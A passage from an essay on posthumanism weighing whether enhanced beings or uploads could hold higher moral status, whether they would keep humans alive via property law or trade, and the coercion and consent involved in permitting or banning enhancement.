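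Agar replies that a threshold may have another above it. A language school may put everyone with moderate Spanish in the same class, although some speak it much better than others, and still have an advanced class above it. Perhaps all living humans belong in the same moral class because the differences between us are fairly small. Beings far beyond the human range might belong in a higher one.

Buchanan objects that nothing could rank above persons, since persons are already inviolable. Agar replies, following Jeff McMahan, that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant if that were the only way to save a town. If saving a million people justified sacrificing one innocent person, it might take saving a billion humans to justify sacrificing one "post-person", Agar's term for a being of higher status.

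Buchanan also asks what the higher status would be, since nobody can describe it. Agar says we should expect this. If the status depended on a mental ability we lack, we couldn't fully understand it, and anyone who did would already have it. He thinks we should in principle defer to sincere beings with much better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

But mathematicians gain nothing from that equation, while post-persons would gain a great deal from concluding that they outranked us. Their sincerity would not be enough, because aristocrats and slave owners could also sincerely believe in their own superiority. Agar shows that higher status is possible, but a claim to it by the beings who would benefit would be poor evidence that they have it. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, as its title suggests, takes the opposite view from Agar's.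 One could argue that a mind able to restore itself from backups and switch off its own pain needs less protection than we do.

Agar concludes that we should not create post-persons, whereas Shiller wants to make way for better beings. Post-persons would be especially "morally needy" because their needs would take precedence over ours. We have no duty to create them, and if we don't, they will have no needs. Having children also creates needs, but a child's needs don't take precedence over everyone else's.

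If Agar is right, creating post-persons would rightly end the moral equality of all persons. Posthumans who treated us as inferiors would be mistaken if Buchanan is right, but we might have no way to correct them.

### Would posthumans keep us?

Torres considers lasting coexistence with posthumans "totally implausible" because they would want the resources we use. Torres also warns of possible ethical motives for getting rid of us, and quotes Yudkowsky asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways".

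The share of their resources that posthumans would have to give up to keep us would change over time. A civilisation that collected all the Sun's energy could leave us the sunlight that falls on the Earth by giving up about one part in two billion. But posthumans would start on Earth, when its land and power stations were the only ones available. They might not leave soon. Hanson expects fast uploads to find even a journey across a city very slow, and to have little interest in space. The early period would therefore probably be the most dangerous for us. Posthumans who wanted us gone out of pity would still want this even if we used very few resources.

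Hanson relies on law and property to protect humans among uploads. He expects that humans would be unable to earn wages but could live on what they owned, like today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". Caplan interprets him as saying that uploads would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Hanson predicts that humans would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth but still get rich. For example, if the economy doubled every month and human wealth doubled every two months, humans who had owned everything at the start would be 64 times as rich after a year but own less than 2 per cent of the total.

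Property rights protect owners only if someone powerful enforces them. Shareholders rely on courts and police because they could not defend a factory against its workers themselves. In Hanson's world, the judges and police would presumably be ems. Hanson expects ems to become mentally inflexible after a few centuries of experience and retire at much slower speeds, which would give them some reason to protect slow owners, including humans. A working em who robbed humans would set a precedent for other ems to rob it once it retired.

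This assumes that the powerful cannot make laws that protect only themselves. The United States protected settlers' property while taking land it had promised by treaty to Native American nations. Hanson also warns that instability in em society would limit how long humans and slow retirees could expect to live. Based on past trends, he suggests that the whole era might last only a year or two. A typical em would experience two years as 2,000, and very few owners have kept their property safe that long.

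Trade offers weaker protection. Even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a less able person, because each can then concentrate on what they do comparatively well. But the less able person may not earn enough to live on. If a machine could do your job for a dollar a day, no employer would pay you more, and you would need other income to eat. Trade also protects us only if posthumans would lose more by taking our goods than by buying them. In Soares's parable, the Ant Queen's drones traded only because the humans were too strong to rob.

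Torres is too confident that humans would quickly disappear. Many posthuman groups of similar strength would need rules to protect themselves from each other, and those rules might protect humans as well. Coexistence would be much less secure if a single group or machine held all the power, because humans would depend entirely on its goodwill.

### Coercion and consent

Humanity could avoid a split if nobody became posthuman or if everybody did, and either would probably require force. Bernal thought that letting a minority leave would avoid the struggle of changing everyone. Bostrom wants people to follow their own consciences about enhancement, with no single solution imposed. But if people choose freely, some will change and others won't.

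A ban on uploading would have to be almost perfect. If all but one person in a million obeyed it willingly, 8,300 people would still disobey, and the future Hanson describes needs only about a thousand people to upload. Governments could monitor brain scanners and large computers more easily than people's intentions, but Hanson says that global limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

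Permitting enhancement would also put pressure on people to enhance themselves. Fukuyama asks whether anyone could realistically refuse once others had moved ahead. Some people who wanted enhancement might be unable to get it. Annas and colleagues call equal access "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their account, fewer than one person in ten had modern medical care.

Protecting equal rights requires much less coercion than keeping everyone biologically alike. A law against enslaving or disenfranchising unaltered humans restrains only people who would do those things, while a ban on enhancement also restrains people who would never harm anyone. Defenders of a ban therefore need to show that equal rights could not survive without it. Annas and colleagues try to show this by predicting genocide, but their prediction is better supported for vastly superior beings than for children with somewhat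 improved genes.

Annas and colleagues say that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide whether to alter the species, and that the United Nations is the only current candidate. Its record is mixed. France and Germany proposed a treaty against human cloning, but after two years of debate, the UN voted in November 2003 to suspend work on it. The vote was 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions and 17 countries absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to also ban research on cloned embryos.

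National laws have achieved more. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries that prohibit inheritable genetic modification, including 29 that have ratified a binding European convention. So humanity can reach wide agreement on such questions without a common government. But that leaves well over 100 countries, and a laboratory could do the work in any one that allows it.

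The UN represents governments, many of which do not represent their own people. The companies that build AI have even less authority to decide for everyone. Torres quotes Sam Altman saying that if he weren't involved, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Torres also claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital minds, which is plausible but untested.

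An adult can consent to having her own brain scanned, but not on behalf of children who are not yet born or neighbours who would have to live among copies of her running a thousand times faster. We don't usually require everyone's consent to a new technology, and cars were introduced without a world vote, but people who regret allowing cars can ban them from their city. People could also refuse to create posthumans now and vote again in fifty years, although some who had hoped for longer lives would have died by then. If people agreed to create posthumans and regretted it, the posthumans would also have a vote on whether to reverse the decision.
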